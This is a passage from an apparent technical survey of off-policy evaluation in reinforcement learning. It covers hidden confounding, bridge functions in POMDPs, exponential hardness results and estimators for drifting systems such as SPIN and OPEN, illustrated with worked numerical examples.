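A bound on future value therefore needs an assumption that links the future to the past. Stationarity is the strongest such assumption because it allows no change. A limit on how much the probabilities can change is weaker and leads to the accumulation bounds above. Estimators that forecast change assume that some pattern in past changes will continue, and worst-case bounds assume that the future system belongs to a specified set.

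Even a simple assumption linking past and present values changes how an analyst should use old data. Suppose one week of logging gives an unbiased estimate of that week's value with a standard error of 0.1, errors are independent across weeks, and the value moves by at most 0.01 a week. Averaging the last $w$ weeks reduces the noise but adds a bias of up to $0.005(w-1)$, because the value may have been different in earlier weeks. The bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.1 with one week of data, falls to 0.048 with six weeks, and rises to 0.26 with a full year. An analyst who assumed stationarity would have used the whole year and reported a standard error of 0.014.

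To predict the value some weeks ahead, the analyst must add another 0.01 for each week. This figure has to come from outside the log, perhaps from earlier deployments of similar apps, because a year of slow change is as compatible with a sudden jump the day after logging stops as it is with more slow change.

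## Theory: hidden states and assumptions that logged data cannot confirm

The error bounds so far assume ignorability. That assumption fails if people chose the actions using information they never recorded, and an estimate can then be badly wrong even though the system has not changed.

### How a hidden state can reverse a comparison

Suppose human coaches decide each hour which users to prompt. Half of the users are receptive and half are weary, and the coaches can tell which by talking to them. The coaches prompt 90% of the weary users, hoping to cheer them up, but only 10% of the receptive ones, and they don't record anyone's state. As before, a receptive user walks with probability 0.6 after a prompt and 0.3 without one, and a weary user walks with probability 0.2 either way.

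| Treatment | Receptive share of those who got it | Walking rate in the log | Walking rate if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 10% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Silence | 90% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Silence looks better than prompting in the log, although prompting everyone would produce 60% more walks than silence. Importance weighting makes the same mistake when the analyst estimates action probabilities from the log alone. The coaches prompt half of all users, so each prompted hour gets a weight of 2. As data accumulates, the estimate for a policy that always prompts converges to the wrong value, 0.24. The correct weights are 10 for a receptive person and 1.11 for a weary one, but using them requires knowing each person's mood. The wrong weights also average exactly 1, so they pass the check that exposed a logging bug earlier.

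Mood is a confounder here because it affects both the action and the outcome. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that confounding can also reverse the estimated ranking of two policies when decisions span several steps. Their example is a POMDP with six hidden states and two observations. Under one setting of the rewards, the behaviour policy is worth 0.59 and the target policy 0.12, but importance weighting, with action probabilities estimated from the observed history, values the target policy at 0.62.

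They then simulated a doctor treating a patient. The log recorded the patient's medical state but not the doctor's mood or her impression of how well the patient looked. It also included noisy signs of both hidden factors, such as software might extract from her notes. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the hidden factors influenced treatment and outcome. With ten million trajectories of four steps each, importance weighting became more biased as this setting increased, and above 0.3 it wrongly ranked the target policy over the behaviour policy. An estimator that used the noisy signs stayed accurate. They also searched for unfavourable cases and found one where strong confounding made their own estimator very noisy, and another where importance weighting had no bias despite the confounding.

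An estimator that treats the observation as the state can err in either direction. Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated 10,000 trajectories of a system with two hidden states and two actions. When the logged action matched the hidden state 75% of the time, this estimator gave 7.0 against a true value of 4.94. When the action matched the state 25% of the time, it gave 3.0 against a true value of 5.03.

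### Readings that stand in for the hidden state

Other data can sometimes replace the missing mood. Suppose the phone classifies each hour as lively or quiet by how often the person picks it up. The reading is lively for 75% of receptive users and 25% of weary ones, and depends on nothing else. The trick is to find a number for each reading such that the average, within each mood, equals the walking rate after a prompt:

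$$0.75\,b(\text{lively})+0.25\,b(\text{quiet})=0.6,\qquad 0.25\,b(\text{lively})+0.75\,b(\text{quiet})=0.2.$$

The solution is $b(\text{lively})=0.8$ and $b(\text{quiet})=0$. Half of all readings are lively, so the average of $b$ over all users is 0.40, the correct value of prompting everyone. A function like $b$, which turns observable readings into the hidden state's value, is called a bridge function.

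The analyst can't write down these two equations, because they contain probabilities for each mood. But a second stand-in can supply equations that use only logged data. Suppose the log also has a reading from an earlier hour, equally informative about the present mood and otherwise unconnected to the coach's choice, the current reading or the walk. Among prompted users whose earlier reading was lively, 37.5% have a lively reading now and 30% walk. Among those whose earlier reading was quiet, the figures are 26.8% and 21.4%. So $b$ must satisfy

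$$0.375\,b(\text{lively})+0.625\,b(\text{quiet})=0.300,$$
$$0.268\,b(\text{lively})+0.732\,b(\text{quiet})=0.214,$$

and apart from rounding the solution is again 0.8 and 0. This works because each group is a blend of the same two moods, and the blend determines both its readings and its walks.

For a general target policy $\pi$ and a single decision, Shi and colleagues write the equation as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b(A,O)\mid A,O^-]=\mathbb{E}[\,R\,\pi(A\mid O)\mid A,O^-],$$

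where $O$ is the current observation and $O^-$ the earlier one. The policy's value is then the average of $b(a,O)$ summed over actions. A similar function can stand in for the importance weight, and their most precise estimator combines both. The equation may have several solutions. Any of them gives the right value, provided that true bridge functions, defined using the hidden state, exist.

In a POMDP, past and future observations provide two views of the hidden state at each step. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that these observations identify the target policy's value if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states and if, for every action, the matrix of current-observation probabilities given the previous observation is invertible. When there are only two possible observations, invertibility means that the previous observation must help predict the current one,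 which it would not do if people's moods were redrawn independently every hour.

Weak stand-ins make the estimate sensitive to small errors well before the matrix stops being invertible. If 52% of receptive users and 48% of weary ones had lively readings, the bridge values would be 5.4 and −4.6. An error of one percentage point in the share of lively readings would then move the estimate by 0.10 walks instead of 0.008. Over many steps, such errors could compound. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (Miao, Qi and Zhang, 2022) solves for one bridge function per step, working backwards from the last, and proves an error bound that grows only polynomially with the horizon. The bound also depends on how strongly the equation at each step magnifies errors.

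These methods can work well when their conditions hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a test in which a related method by Bennett and Kallus ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of cases where naive estimators failed. But many of these methods assume that logged actions depended only on the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) allows the actions to depend on the observations as well, but requires an extra stand-in for the reward.

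### Future-dependent value functions

Stand-ins are also useful without confounding, when importance weighting is unbiased but very noisy over long horizons. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, avoid multiplying weights by looking for a function $g$ of the next few observations and actions, $F$, whose average in each hidden state $S$ equals the target policy's value from that state:

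$$\mathbb{E}[g(F)\mid S]=V^{\pi}(S).$$

They call $g$ a future-dependent value function. The analyst can't use this definition directly, because $S$ is hidden, but any such $g$ also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid O)}{\beta(A\mid O)}\{R+\gamma g(F')\}-g(F)\;\Big|\;H\right]=0,$$

where $H$ is the recent history, $F'$ is the future seen from one step later and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In words, the value now should equal the present reward plus the discounted value one step later, after reweighting for a single action.

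Solving this equation gives the right value under three conditions. The future must carry enough information about the hidden state for a solution to exist, the history must carry enough to rule out wrong solutions, and the log must cover the hidden states and actions that the target policy would produce. With finitely many hidden states, the first two conditions hold if the table of future probabilities in each hidden state has rank equal to the number of states, and the corresponding table for histories does too. Longer futures make the rank condition easier to meet but require estimating more.

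The resulting error bound has no explicit term that grows exponentially with the horizon. Uehara and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, with noise added to the sensors. With 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps each, the method had a lower mean squared error than both importance weighting and a method that ignored the hidden state.

### When the sensor changes

A bridge function depends on how the hidden state produces readings, so a change in the sensor can invalidate it. Suppose a phone update makes lively readings rarer, so that 60% of receptive users and 20% of weary ones now register as lively. Moods and prompts work as before, so prompting everyone is still worth 0.40. But only 40% of all readings are now lively, so the old bridge function gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The correct bridge values after the update are 1 for a lively reading and 0 otherwise.

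We can see that lively readings fell, but we can't identify the cause from the fall alone. If bad weather had made 70% of users weary and the sensor had stayed the same, 40% of readings would also have been lively. Prompting everyone would then be worth 0.32. The old bridge function gives 0.32 whether the weather or the sensor changed, but that value is correct only if it was the weather.

An update halfway through the log causes a similar problem, because no single function fits both halves. The method of Miao and colleagues can handle this if the update arrives at the same step of every trajectory, since it learns a separate function for each step. If phones update on different days, the method would need each reading labelled with its version. With future-dependent value functions, a new behaviour policy may also require a new $g$, because the future $F$ includes that policy's actions.

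*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines confounded data from several settings to choose a policy for another one. It starts from a causal diagram that marks every mechanism that may differ between settings. The diagram determines which results carry over and which the analyst must estimate again. In the bad-weather case, the bridge function carries over and only the mix of readings needs updating. After the phone update, the analyst must learn the bridge function again. The method depends on marking the right mechanisms in the diagram.

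### Policies with memory and models of the wrong size

Many useful policies depend on history, such as one that stops prompting anyone who has ignored three prompts that day. Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs* that no model-free method can tractably evaluate such policies in general. They define a model-free method as one that queries the target policy only on histories in the log.

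The proof uses a simple system with two actions, left and right, and two target policies that behave identically unless every action so far has been left. After an all-left history, one policy finishes with left and earns 1, while the other finishes with right and earns 0. Under a random behaviour policy, the probability of an all-left history halves at every step. If the log doesn't contain that history, a model-free method can't distinguish the two policies, even when given an exact description of how the system works.

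Simulating the policies would settle the matter at once. Zhang and Jiang therefore fit a POMDP by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate model that makes the log most probable, and run the target policy in it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$H^2\,C_F^2\,C_{\text{eff}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is now the horizon, $n$ the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal M|$ the number of candidate models. $C_F$ measures how hard it is to infer the hidden state from the logged future, and $C_{\text{eff}}$ measures how well the log covers what the target policy does. With these constants fixed, doubling the horizon requires 16 times as much data. This bound requires a behaviour policy without memory. A similar one allows memory if the current observation alone says enough about the hidden state.

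Both bounds assume that the candidates include the true model, with the right number of hidden states. A model with too many states can make evaluation harder even if it reproduces the system perfectly. In another of Zhang and Jiang's examples, the true system has one hidden state at each step before the last, but two candidate models have a separate state for every possible action sequence. One candidate behaves exactly like the true system. The other differs only after an unbroken run of right actions, which the target policy would produce. Until such a run appears in the log, the two models fit equally well, and the number of trajectories needed again grows exponentially with the horizon.

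A different guarantee holds even when the model has too many or too few hidden states, provided that the logged future is informative about the hidden state in every candidate model and the behaviour policy has no memory. If even the best candidate fits imperfectly, the error bound includes its average loss in log-likelihood per trajectory, $\varepsilon$, under a square root. Even a loss of 0.0001 has a square root of 0.01, which the factor $H^2$ raises to 1 at a horizon of 10. That is a tenth of the largest possible total reward, before the other constants are included. More data doesn't shrink this part of the bound. Drift can create such a misfit, because a system that switches between regimes has an extra hidden state that a model built before the switch may lack.

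### Two corridors that look the same

Zhang and Jiang left open the case where the behaviour policy has memory and only the longer future reveals the hidden state. They conjectured that no method could guarantee an accurate estimate in this case from a reasonable amount of data. Two papers proved this conjecture in 2026. Luo and colleagues wrote one of them, and their example of a hidden bit erased with probability 3/4 at each step was described earlier. Jajoo (2026) wrote the other, *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, and checked its main proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

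In Jajoo's construction, an agent walks down one of two corridors that look identical. At each step, it can continue in its corridor or take a gate to either corridor 0 or corridor 1. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in corridor 0 and 3/4 in corridor 1. The two candidate systems differ only in which corridor the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its expected reward is 1/4 in one system and 3/4 in the other.

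The behaviour policy picks its first action at random. It then continues with probability 2/3 at each step until it takes a gate, and from then on it chooses its most recent gate with probability 2/3. Each remaining action has probability 1/6.

This log is excellent by the usual standards. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6, and after the first step the agent is in each corridor at least a third of the time. The log also indicates the current corridor, because the behaviour policy tends to repeat its gates. The gate to one of the corridors has probability 2/3 when the agent is already there and 1/6 when it is not. These figures do not worsen as the horizon grows.

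But once the agent takes a gate, the gate determines its corridor, and nothing that happens afterwards depends on where it started. Only episodes with no gates can distinguish the systems. Jajoo calculates how many episodes the best possible estimator needs to get within 1/8 of the true value 90% of the time, even if it knows both candidate systems in full:

| Horizon | Share of episodes with no gates | Episodes needed |
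|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8% | 43 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 219 |
| 12 | 0.58% | 1,110 |
| 16 | 0.11% | 5,618 |
| 20 | 0.023% | 28,441 |
| 24 | 0.0045% | 143,982 |

These logs contain an average of about 6.4 informative episodes each. In simulations with 512 logs per row, the estimator failed between 8.6% and 10.2% of the time, close to the predicted 10%. Drift could also go unnoticed because informative episodes are rare. At a horizon of 24, a change in where the first step leads could cut the target policy's value from 3/4 to 1/4 while affecting only about one logged episode in 22,000.

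Better data removes the difficulty. Jajoo shows that seven episodes collected with the target policy are enough at any horizon, as are four logged episodes that record the corridor after the first step. Assumptions about memory can also help. In *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, Zhu and Lu (2026) assume that policies act similarly and earn similar rewards at similar beliefs about the hidden state. An analyst can then treat histories that lead to similar beliefs as one, and the exponential growth disappears if old observations also lose their influence quickly enough. Old observations don't lose their influence in the corridor example, because an agent that keeps continuing never leaves the corridor it first entered. The mixing condition behind Hu and Wager's partial-history bound excludes this example too.

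Luo and colleagues prove that their exponential lower bound on the data required holds even if the analyst knows the exact probabilities with which hidden states generate later observations, averaged over the behaviour policy's histories. A polynomial amount of data is enough if the log covers actions and histories well and some function of the observable future gives the right value after every individual history without varying too much.

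They also study an extra sensor that reads the hidden bit before the system erases it. If the sensor's accuracy is known, reading a fixed share of trajectories makes the required amount of data independent of the horizon. An unknown bias in the sensor brings the exponential cost back, unless the analyst also reads some bits after an erasure, when their distribution is known, and uses them for calibration. With $u$ early reads and $v$ calibration reads per trajectory, the number of trajectories needed is proportional to

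$$\frac{1}{4^{-(H-1)}+uv/(u+v)}.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both 0.1, the denominator is at least 0.05 at any horizon, while without calibration it is about one four-millionth at a horizon of 12. Sensor drift can introduce this kind of unknown bias, so calibration reads from before the drift may no longer help.

### What a log can refute

A log can contradict some of these assumptions but can't fully confirm any of them.

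| Assumption | Evidence in the log against it | What needs outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded action probabilities are correct | Actions occur at different rates | Whether the choices also depended on something unrecorded |
| The log covers the target policy's actions | Missing actions or a tiny effective sample size | Whether coverage holds in every hidden state |
| The model has enough hidden states | Readings too varied for the model to produce | Whether rarer states exist |
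| The stand-ins are informative | The earlier reading doesn't predict the current one | Whether they distinguish every hidden state |
| The stand-ins are linked only through the hidden state | In some cases, bridge equations with no solution | How the readings come about |
| There is no confounding | None | Who chose the actions, and what they knew |
| Nothing changes after the log ends | None | What could change, and how fast |

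The check on the number of states works because, with two moods, the readings in any group are a blend of the same two patterns. If the log contains three patterns that cannot all be blends of any two, the two-mood model is wrong. Testing whether the observations alone have the Markov property can also reveal a missing state.

The analyst can partly check coverage within hidden states. If the coaches never prompted a receptive person, every prompted user would be weary. Among prompted users, the earlier reading would then not help predict the current one, and the bridge equations would no longer have a unique solution. In the corridor example, the analyst knows both policies and can calculate that gate-free episodes are rare, even though the standard coverage figures look adequate.

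Confounding leaves no such trace in the data. The coaches' log could equally have come from an app that tosses a coin each hour and whose prompts really reduce walking from 29% to 24%. Recording more readings doesn't rule this out, because a behaviour policy that used only those readings could have produced any pattern of readings, actions and walks. Shi and colleagues say that the data can't test the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Methods based on bridge functions replace that assumption with assumptions about the stand-ins, and *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that bridge functions exist and calls this assumption standard.

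The company could instead guarantee ignorability for part of the log by randomizing prompts. If the app overruled the coaches in a random tenth of hours and tossed a coin to decide whether to send a prompt, the walking rates in those hours would be 0.40 after a prompt and 0.25 without one. The difference between these rates and those in the rest of the log would show how much the coaches' choices had distorted the comparison.

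## Simulation studies: how evaluation methods perform as drift speeds up

Identical logs can precede different futures, so any estimator for a drifting system needs some assumption in place of stationarity. Simulations show how useful such an assumption is, because the experimenter sets the speed of the drift and, unlike someone who has only a log of past data, can run the target policy to find its true value.

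### Averaging only the recent past

In *When People Change their Mind*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) study recommender systems that show a user one item and record whether the user likes it. Each decision stands alone, so every record has a single importance ratio instead of a product of many. They assume that a policy's value changes by at most $k$ from one step to the next, rather than assuming stationarity.

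The standard estimator averages all $t$ weighted rewards in the log. As in the earlier example of weekly averages, old records add a bias, here of up to

$$\frac{k(t-1)}{2},$$

which grows as the log grows. If you average only the latest $\tau$ records, the limit is $k(\tau-1)/2$ however long the log becomes. The price is a variance proportional to $1/\tau$, which no longer shrinks as data accumulates. A gentler version keeps every record but multiplies its weight by a factor $\alpha$ for each step of age. On a long log, its limits on bias and variance equal those of a window of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ records, or about 20,000 for $\alpha=0.9999$.

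Under these formulas, if one weighted reward has variance $v$, the best window is about $(2v/k^2)^{1/3}$ records long. If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the limit on the root-mean-square error doubles. This limit therefore grows much more slowly than the speed of drift, provided that the analyst knows $k$ and adjusts the window.

Jagerman and colleagues ran their experiments on records of the artists people played on LastFM and the websites people bookmarked on Delicious. At each step, a policy chose among 25 items, one of which was right. The researchers sorted users by taste into ten groups and built one artificial user who passed through all ten, either gradually or in sudden jumps. The behaviour policy chose its top-ranked item 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The researchers trained ten target policies, each on one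 group, and found their true values by running each policy for 20,000 interactions at a time. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Estimator | LastFM, gradual | LastFM, sudden | LastFM, no drift | Delicious, gradual | Delicious, sudden | Delicious, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 6.03 | 7.79 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Sliding window | 1.71 | 3.04 | 1.66 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
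| Decaying weights | 1.54 | 2.98 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

With gradual drift on LastFM, decaying weights halved the typical error, from 0.078 to 0.039. Sudden jumps, which violate the assumption about $k$, roughly doubled the squared error of both moving averages. For $\tau$ steps after a jump, the window mixes old and new tastes, and the bias limit does not hold. The moving averages were still much more accurate than the standard estimator. When nothing drifted, discarding old data raised the squared error by 19% to 40% on LastFM and more than doubled it on Delicious.

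The researchers chose the window lengths that gave the smallest errors against the true values, which a practitioner would not have. They also tested an adaptive version that estimates $k$ from the difference between two moving averages and continually adjusts the window. Without drift, this version cut the penalty on LastFM to between 8% and 19%. But it has its own tuning parameters, which the researchers set in the same way.

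### Forecasting the next value

A moving average estimates a policy's present value, but a company about to deploy the policy needs its future value. If the value is falling steadily, an average of the past will be too high. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues argued in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017) that evaluation under drift is a forecasting problem. They compute an importance-weighted estimate for each past episode and treat these estimates as a time series. They then extend the series with ARIMA, a standard forecasting model that predicts the next value from recent values, changes and errors. Instead of stationarity, they assume that the pattern in the series will continue.

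The simulation was a version of mountain car, a common test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's acceleration fell slightly with each episode to imitate wear, and returns dropped from about −400 to −650 over the run. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 17.2, compared with 68.2 for the average of all past episodes.

They then turned to real marketing data, where the reward was an order on a company's website. In three years of data from one customer of the software company Adobe, orders per visit rose so much that chance could not plausibly explain the difference between the first 500 days and the next 500. Across three companies' data, forecasting helped most where drift was strongest:

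| Drift in the data | Error of the forecast | Error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.0033 | 0.0068 |
| Mild | 0.00025 | 0.00029 |
| Little | About equal | About equal |

These errors are less informative than those from the simulation, because nobody knew the policies' true values. Thomas and colleagues compared each prediction with the next importance-weighted estimate, which is noisy. The noise inflates both methods' errors by nearly the same amount, so the ranking is still meaningful, but the figures don't show how close either method came to the true values.

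The forecast can fail after a sudden change. Thomas and colleagues give the example of media coverage that quickly changes public opinion of a product. The forecast would follow the old trend until enough new episodes had arrived. Their method also has no theoretical guarantee and no confidence interval.

### Unsafe updates and the danger of slow drift

A forecast without an interval is hard to use when deciding whether to change a patient's treatment. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) provides an interval. Its procedure, SPIN, replaces an existing policy only if a statistical test indicates that the new policy will perform better in a future episode.

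They first considered limiting how much transitions and rewards can change between episodes, but the resulting bound on a policy's value, like the accumulation bounds earlier, was too loose to be useful. They instead assumed that every policy's expected performance follows a smooth curve made from a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, and that each episode adds independent noise with mean zero. Stationarity is the special case in which the curve is flat.

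SPIN splits the log in two. It uses one part to search for the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence limit on future performance. It uses the other for the safety test, since a policy that was the best of many on the first part may have ranked first by luck. The test forecasts the performance of both the candidate and the existing policy, because the existing policy's performance is drifting too. If the candidate's lower limit is above the existing policy's upper limit, the candidate replaces it. Each limit may fail 2.5% of the time, which keeps the intended rate of bad updates below 5%.

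Only one history is available, so Chandak and colleagues compute the intervals with the wild bootstrap. They fit a curve to the past importance-weighted estimates, randomly keep or flip the sign of each leftover error, add the errors back to the curve and fit it again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could have varied. The method works even if some episodes are much noisier than others, which importance weighting tends to cause. Coverage approaches its nominal level as the number of episodes grows, if the smooth-curve assumption holds.

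In one simulation, a recommender served users whose interests followed a seasonal cycle, and the existing policy was nearly optimal at the start. The main comparison was with a similar safety test that assumes stationarity. The table shows how often each procedure chose a policy that was worse than the existing one.

| Procedure | No drift | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
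| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

Among the drifting systems, the stationary test failed most often on the slowest one. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster swings in reward made the estimates noisier and widened the intervals, so fewer changes passed the test. When drift was slow, the intervals were narrow enough for a change to pass but were still centred on past performance. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which coverage depended only on the size of the shift relative to the standard error. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more "deceptive" than fast ones, contrary to the common view that assuming stationarity is harmless when a system changes slowly.

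The failure rate was zero without drift, so it must rise before it falls as drift speeds up, and drift much slower than speed 1 would probably cause fewer failures. The table also counts tiny and large losses equally, so it doesn't show that slow drift does more harm. On average, the stationary test still improved on the existing policy by 0.12 at speed 1 and by 0.07 at the two higher speeds. SPIN gained more, at 0.28, 0.21 and 0.18. But without drift, SPIN gained only 0.62, against 0.85 for the stationary test.

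SPIN's failure rate was slightly above 5% at the two higher speeds. The wild bootstrap has no guaranteed coverage with limited data, and the researchers also reused test data from one update to the next, so successive tests were not independent. A second experiment simulated type 1 diabetes in a patient whose sensitivity to insulin changed over time. Performance in this simulation need not follow a smooth curve exactly. The two procedures improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target.

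A larger violation of the assumption removes the protection altogether. If a robot is damaged or gets new sensors, its performance can change abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier episodes gives no valid limit on its later performance. The researchers suggest checking how well the curve fits before using the method, although a good fit to past data can't rule out a later abrupt change. SPIN also requires the drift to be passive.

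### When the policy causes the drift

With active drift, as in the earlier example of the walking-or-running robot, the past trend depends on which policy was in use. Chandak and colleagues, who devised that example, built the OPEN estimator for this situation.

In their model, each episode $i$ has its own POMDP, $M_i$, and $M_{i+1}$ depends on $M_i$ and on what happened during episode $i$, including the actions. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the target policy's value in $M_i$. Instead of stationarity, they assume that the distribution of $J_{i+1}(\pi)$ depends only on $J_i(\pi)$ and on the policy used in episode $i$, and that this dependence is the same for every episode. The robot's performance may decline every day, but the rule that links today's performance and today's policy to tomorrow's performance stays fixed.

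**The two uses of importance weights.** The first is the usual one. Weighting the reward from each logged episode gives $\hat J_i(\pi)$, an estimate of what the target policy would have earned in that episode. But the changes from one estimate to the next still reflect the wear that the behaviour policy caused. To correct for that, OPEN multiplies each estimate by the importance weight of the episode before it:

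$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid J_i(\pi)]=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid M_i].$$

Changes that followed target-like behaviour then count for more.

Suppose each day of running lowers both of the robot's rewards by 1% from the next day on, while walking does no damage. The behaviour policy runs on 20% of days, and the target policy would run on 80%. In the log, rewards shrink by 0.2% a day on average. The weight is 4 for a day of running and 0.25 for a day of walking, so the weighted average of the daily factor by which rewards change is 0.2 × 4 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.992. This is a decline of 0.8% a day, which is correct for the target policy.

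The second weight can reverse the choice between policies. Suppose the starting rewards are 10 for running and 8 for walking. If we forecast the next 200 days by continuing the logged trend, the target policy earns 7.9 a day and the behaviour policy earns 6.9. The target policy would actually earn 4.8 a day, because it would wear out the motors four times as fast.

To forecast further ahead, the analyst has to learn the rule that links one episode's value to the next. In the simplest case, this means estimating a slope $\theta$, which is 0.992 for the robot. The analyst has only noisy estimates of the current value, and noise in the input of a regression pulls the estimated slope towards zero however much data there is. The noise in the input and the noise in the output are correlated because both contain the weight $\rho_i$, but Chandak and colleagues' formula for the shrinkage treats them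 as uncorrelated. In the robot example, the correlation makes the shrinkage milder, and the estimated slope tends to 0.953. The error is still serious, because the forecast would halve every two weeks instead of every three months.

Their solution is an instrumental variable, which is a quantity correlated with the true input but not with the noise in its measurement. The estimate from the previous episode qualifies, because its value helps predict the current performance but not the current estimation error. OPEN first predicts each estimate from the one before and then uses these predictions as the input to the main regression. When both relationships are linear, the slope is

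$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}}{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\hat J_i},$$

which converges to the correct value, 0.992 for the robot. Applying the rule repeatedly then gives a forecast for as many future episodes as the analyst wants.

The weighting can make the result extremely noisy. In the walking app, the product of the weights for two consecutive twelve-hour days can reach about 79,000, and a thousand such pairs would have an effective sample size below one. The final version of OPEN reduces the variance by scaling the weights to sum to one and applying them to the squared errors of the regression instead of to the rewards. It still gives the correct slope in the limit.

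**The experiments.** Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated systems:

| System | What drifts | Type of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robot | Rewards fall after running | Active |
| Mountain car | Acceleration weakens in proportion to the car's average speed in the last episode | Active |
| Type 1 diabetes | The patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption swing between two settings | Passive |
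| Medical evacuation with four air ambulances serving 34 zones | Urgent calls become more and less frequent, and ambulances get slower with use | Both |

Each log had 2,000 episodes, and the task was to predict the target policy's performance over the next 200. To measure its true performance, the researchers copied the simulated system at the end of the log and ran the target policy through 30 possible futures. They repeated every experiment 30 times at each speed of drift. They compared OPEN with a weighted average of the whole log, a weighted average of the latest 400 episodes, and an earlier forecasting method that, like SPIN, fits a curve of sine and cosine waves.

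Averaging the whole log worked well without drift, but its bias grew as drift sped up. Curve fitting tracked the changes better but still did worse than OPEN on the systems with active drift, as expected, since it treats all drift as passive. OPEN also did better on the diabetes simulator, even though the drift there was passive. On that simulator, a curve with too few waves missed the trend, and one with too many fitted the noise and extrapolated badly. When drift was fast, OPEN's variance sometimes became large enough to raise its mean squared error.

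In the three larger systems, the behaviour policy was an equal mixture of the target policy and random choice, which made evaluation easier because no single ratio could exceed 2. In mountain car, the researchers also repeated each action ten times to keep the episodes short.

OPEN's assumption fails if past performance gives no sign of future performance. Chandak and colleagues describe an industrial motor that wears down without any visible effect until it breaks. The forecast would look good until the motor broke. A milder problem, which is easier to fix, arises when performance follows a regular wave, because its current level doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Two past values do show this, and OPEN can use many.

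OPEN gives no confidence interval, and the researchers say it would be "irresponsible" to use it unchanged where safety is at stake. A practitioner may therefore have to choose between a confidence interval that ignores drift and a forecast that allows for drift but has no interval.

### Using old data only to make predictions

Valid confidence intervals are possible under a stricter assumption. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) assume that a system changes only at known times, such as the start of each week, and is stationary in between. (Change-point methods, by contrast, have to find those times.) The analyst wants to estimate the policy's current value using plenty of data from earlier periods and a little from the current one.

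A sliding window treats old rewards as if they were current. Liu and colleagues instead use old data to fit a prediction $\hat r(s,a)$ of the reward for each situation and action, and correct it with new data:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right].$$

This sum uses only records from the current interval. Suppose the prediction based on last month's log is that people walk after 50% of prompts, but this month they walk after only 30%. For a policy that always prompts, the first term is 0.5 and the weighted errors in the new data average −0.2, so the estimate tends to the correct value of 0.3. An outdated prediction makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

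A regression that rescales and shifts the old prediction to fit the new rewards can reduce the noise. Using the same new data twice introduces a bias that shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the standard error, so the usual 95% interval is valid in large samples.

They tested the regression-assisted estimator on two recommendation problems. One used YouTube data with rewards that rose and fell in noisy waves. The other used film ratings from about 2,000 MovieLens users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. The estimator's confidence intervals had the desired coverage and were the narrowest of those that did. Sliding-window estimates did not have the desired coverage, on MovieLens even when the window included just one earlier period. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the window length, while the regression-assisted estimator's hardly did. In a third test, with sequences of ten decisions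 and ten new trajectories per period, the regression-assisted estimator again gave valid confidence intervals and generally had the lowest error.

If the system changes partway through an interval, the new data come from two systems, and the estimate describes a mixture of them. The method also doesn't predict the value in the next interval unless the analyst adds a forecast. When Liu and colleagues added one, their estimator gave the best predictions in most cases, but not on MovieLens with few new records. Some sliding windows that had estimated the current value well predicted the next one badly. The researchers suggest that fitting a forecast to many estimates may cancel the noise in them, which would make unbiased estimates more useful for forecasting even if they are noisier.

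### Patterns that return

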